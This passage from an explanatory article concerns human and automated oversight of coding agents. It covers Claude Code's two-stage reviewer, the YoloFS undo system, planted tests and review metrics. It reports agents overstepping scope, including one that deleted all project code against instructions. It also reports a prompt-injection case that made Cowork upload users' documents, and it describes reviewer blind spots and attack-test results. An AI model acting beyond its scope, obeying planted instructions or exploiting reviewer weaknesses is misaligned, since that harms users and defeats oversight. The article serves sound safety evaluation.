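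Boundaries can also fail. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has to connect to Anthropic's servers, and an outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make it use that connection to upload a user's documents to an attacker's account. Anthropic now blocks requests that don't carry the user's session credentials. It also found that the parts it built failed more often than established isolation software, which is a reason for companies to use established software rather than build their own.

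Anthropic doesn't expect office workers to judge shell commands, so Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one. This provides stronger separation, but the virtual machine takes longer to start and stops a company's security software from seeing what the agent does.

### Undo

If people can reverse an agent's mistakes, they don't have to predict what each command will do. Many developers already use Git to record versions of a project, but it doesn't cover files outside the project or those the developer has told it to ignore. An agent can also delete Git's records.

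Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS to fill these gaps. It puts all of the agent's changes in a separate holding area and leaves the original files alone. After each command, it takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed, and the agent can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong. At the end, the user reviews all the changes together and decides whether to keep them, a decision the agent can't make itself.

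The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command secretly did damage. Without YoloFS, Claude Code avoided the damage in only one task, by asking the user before it went ahead. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In one of these, a program meant to format code had deleted two documents. In the other three tasks, Claude accepted the changes as normal. For example, a script for publishing a project deleted the original source code after copying it, and Claude took this to be part of publishing. The user could still have rejected these changes at the end.

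YoloFS also reduced interruptions. On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code needed 0.4 user responses per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without, and it succeeded about equally often. OpenAI's Codex also needed only 0.4, because of its sandbox. The remaining YoloFS prompts were easier to understand because they were about access to a particular file, so the user didn't have to interpret a command.

In these tests, a program took the user's place and always chose "allow", so the results don't show whether users would notice the missing source code in their final review. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code. In a real project, the list of changes might be so long that people would skim it.

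Undo can't reverse a leak, because an attacker who has seen a password still knows it. YoloFS therefore asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files. Leaked secrets made up 17% of the harmful operations in Zhong and colleagues' reports. Undo also can't recall an email or restore a database on another computer.

### Plans and checkpoints

Reviewing a plan takes one decision, while reviewing each command may take dozens. If a task needs 50 commands and each prompt takes five seconds to read, a developer could spend two minutes on a plan and still save time.

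Users reject plans far more often than single commands, but researchers don't seem to have tested whether people notice a dangerous step in a plan.

Agents also don't always do what they agreed to do. In 50 of Zhong and colleagues' reports, the agent understood the task but went beyond its scope. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all the project's code. In 28 reports, the agent lost the user's instructions during compaction, as Summer Yue's agent seems to have done. A good plan would have prevented either problem only if software had enforced it, for example by letting the agent change only the files named in the plan.

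A checkpoint makes the agent stop, ideally just before it does something irreversible. The engineers Vorwerck interviewed had chosen their own checkpoints. The Nuro engineer uses auto mode for his own code but approves each action when Claude reviews a colleague's work. A manager at Garner Health requires approval before an agent sends messages to other people. An engineer at Gusto checks every action by hand when working on live systems. These choices are sensible, but they come from customers that Anthropic selected for a promotional article, and nobody measured how many mistakes the checks caught.

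In Yan's experiment, people didn't catch a larger share of overreach when a model cut the decisions they had to make from 18 to 10. Reducing the number of prompts is therefore probably not enough, and a checkpoint should also show the person what is about to happen and why it matters.

The main drawback of checkpoints is that the agent has to wait. One of Nuro's agents worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and had three proposed code changes ready in the morning. If it had reached a checkpoint at 11 p.m., it might have waited all night. Holding the changes for approval, as YoloFS does, would let the agent continue with work that can still be undone.

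### How Claude Code's automated reviewer works

In auto mode, Claude Code first sorts actions by how much harm they could do. It lets the agent read files and edit the project without review, because developers can usually reverse those edits. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the reviewer, unless a narrow allow rule covers them.

The reviewer is a language model that checks each action in up to two stages. The first is a quick filter that answers only "block" or "allow" and has instructions to block when in doubt. Actions it allows can run. When it blocks one, the model considers the same information again, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the filter, so Anthropic avoids the expense of the slower reasoning for them.

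The reviewer sees what the user wrote and what the agent is trying to do. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the reviewer so that the agent can't talk it into approving something. Anthropic also hides the contents of web pages and files, which might contain an attacker's instructions. A separate check scans those contents and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

Anthropic tested the design on real actions by its employees and on simulated attempts to steal data:

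| | Harmless actions wrongly blocked | Real overreach missed | Simulated data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |
| Number of cases | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |

The slower check therefore made the reviewer much less annoying but less safe. Suppose 10 actions in 10,000 are dangerous. The quick filter alone would block about nine of them along with 849 harmless actions, so only 1% of its blocks would be correct. With both stages, the reviewer would block about eight dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones, so 17% of its blocks would be correct. Anthropic accepted more misses to avoid hundreds of false alarms that might have driven users back to bypass mode.

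Because the 17% comes from only 52 cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so they leave out any overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. The reviewer could make the same mistake when a user approves a vague plan, by taking the approval as permission for more than the user meant.

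When the reviewer blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason and tells it to look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user. If the agent is running in an automated process with no user to ask, the program stops.

### How well does it work?

In the later test with paid testers, the reviewer's 89% catch rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. The 89% isn't necessarily an improvement on the 83% from the earlier test, because the later commands were plainly dangerous, while the 52 earlier cases involved an agent doing too much while trying to help. Anthropic didn't report how many harmless commands the reviewer blocked in the later test.

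In this test, adding a tired person to an automated reviewer would have helped very little. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked only six that the reviewer allowed. If both had checked every command and either could have blocked it, they would have caught 943 of the 1,053, or just under 90%.

Anthropic's data from real work also favour the reviewer, but less clearly. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users chose their own mode, so they may have used auto mode for safer tasks. The sessions also came only from accounts that let Anthropic use their data.

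A difference in how often sessions are flagged could also produce the gap. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and six in each mode involved serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 250 auto mode sessions and 95 manual ones, including all the harmful ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 2.4% and 6.3%, even though both modes were equally safe. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to report harm as a share of all sessions.

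Tests with deliberate attacks produced mixed but mostly good results:

- Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted simulated attacks into real coding sessions. The reviewer missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic had strengthened it. On attacks that Anthropic never saw, the stronger version caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.
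- Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, made 720 attempts to hijack agents with hidden instructions. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automated reviewer, 5.83% succeeded.

The hijacking test is a weak measure of Claude Code's reviewer, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Claude models in bypass mode, which had no reviewer. It is more informative for Codex, where 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and no reviewer. Codex's reviewer therefore seems to have stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published these results.

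### Could people rely on the reviewer too much?

A good reviewer may encourage people to take more risks, such as giving the agent access to more systems, running several sessions at once or no longer looking at the results. The Nuro engineer often runs three or four sessions in parallel, and Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default.

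The paid testers let through 86% of dangerous commands and the reviewer let through 11%, so agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many to cancel out the benefit. But a developer who used to read every command carefully could be worse off even if agents attempted no more than before. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for such people.

No independent study seems to have measured whether people become careless after they switch to an automated reviewer. Users could also easily misjudge how well the reviewer works. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a blocked action, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the reviewer is useful. Mistaken blocks alone could produce that figure. If the reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session of 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one block. To judge the reviewer, Gusto would need to know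 how many of the blocks were correct.

People can oversee agents in more useful ways than approving every command. The reviewer most often goes wrong on vague requests, where only the user knows what they meant. Users can help by giving precise instructions, such as "delete only my local branches". When the reviewer is unsure, asking the user a specific question about what they meant would probably get a more careful answer than asking them to approve another command. People also have to decide which systems the agent can reach, and to check finished work for mistakes that a reviewer of single actions would miss.

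### Planted tests

Airports test baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and revealing afterwards that they were fake. A company could do the same with permission prompts by occasionally showing a dangerous command that the software will never run.

Planted tests are a good way to measure attention, as Anthropic's experiment and the mammogram study showed. A company's test wouldn't need to be large. If 50 developers each saw two planted commands and caught 14% of them overall, the true rate would probably be within seven percentage points of that.

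It is less clear that tests would keep people alert. In theory, they help by making dangerous commands less rare, but that takes many tests. If one real prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a company would have to add about nine fake dangerous prompts per 1,000 real ones to raise the share to 1%. In Wolfe's experiment, people still missed 30% of targets at that rate. They missed 16% when the share was 10%, but reaching that would take about 110 fakes per 1,000. A developer with 100 real prompts a day would then also see 11 fake ones, which might cause fatigue.

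Feedback might matter more than how often people are prompted. Programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study caught more hidden defects just after a visible failure, but the effect may have worn off after a single trouble-free task. A developer who had just approved a fake command to delete a database might read the next few prompts carefully, then go back to approving them without reading.

The tests also have to be realistic. If every planted command is obviously destructive, developers may learn to spot the tests without getting better at noticing subtle dangers. Worse, someone who expects tests may approve a real command because they assume it's fake. Companies also shouldn't punish people who fail, because the easiest way to pass is to refuse anything unfamiliar.

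Automated reviewers need planted tests too. These are much easier to run than tests of human reviewers, because a company can put thousands of cases through a model without interrupting anyone and repeat them whenever the model or its instructions change.

### What should a company measure?

Approval rates alone show very little, so a company that uses agents needs several other figures:

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
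|---|---|---|
| Share of planted dangerous actions that people and automated reviewers block | Whether review catches harm | Obvious tests make it too high |
| Share of harmless actions that they block | Whether they catch danger only by refusing a lot | People also refuse when they change their minds |
| Share of sessions without prompts or an automated reviewer | How much work nobody checks | A long, risky session counts the same as a short one |
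| Share of actions that run under broad allow rules | Gaps in sessions that seem supervised | Most of these actions are harmless |
| Number of prompts per person, by type of command | Which prompts to fix first | It also falls when people switch to bypass mode |
| Share of prompts that lead to a refusal or a change | Which prompts waste people's time | It is low for any rare danger |
| Share of test deletions that staff can reverse, and how long they take | Whether undo works in practice | It doesn't cover leaks |

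Software companies already use a measure similar to the share of prompts that lead to a change. *Long term static analysis rule quality monitoring using true negatives* describes how they judge a code-checking rule by how often developers change their code in response. A low rate is good evidence that a rule produces false alarms or gives advice that people can't use. For a permission prompt, a low rate is a reason to look more closely but not enough to justify removing the prompt, because one that prevents a single disaster a year will also have a very low rate.

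The catch rate and the share of unchecked sessions are most useful together. Suppose a reviewer catches 89% of dangerous actions in the sessions it checks, but 25% of sessions run without it. If dangerous actions are spread evenly across sessions, the reviewer stops about 67% of them in total. Improving its catch rate to 95% would raise the total only to 71%, while reducing unchecked sessions to 5% would raise it to 85%. With human reviewers who catch 13.6% of dangerous actions, improving the catch rate matters more.
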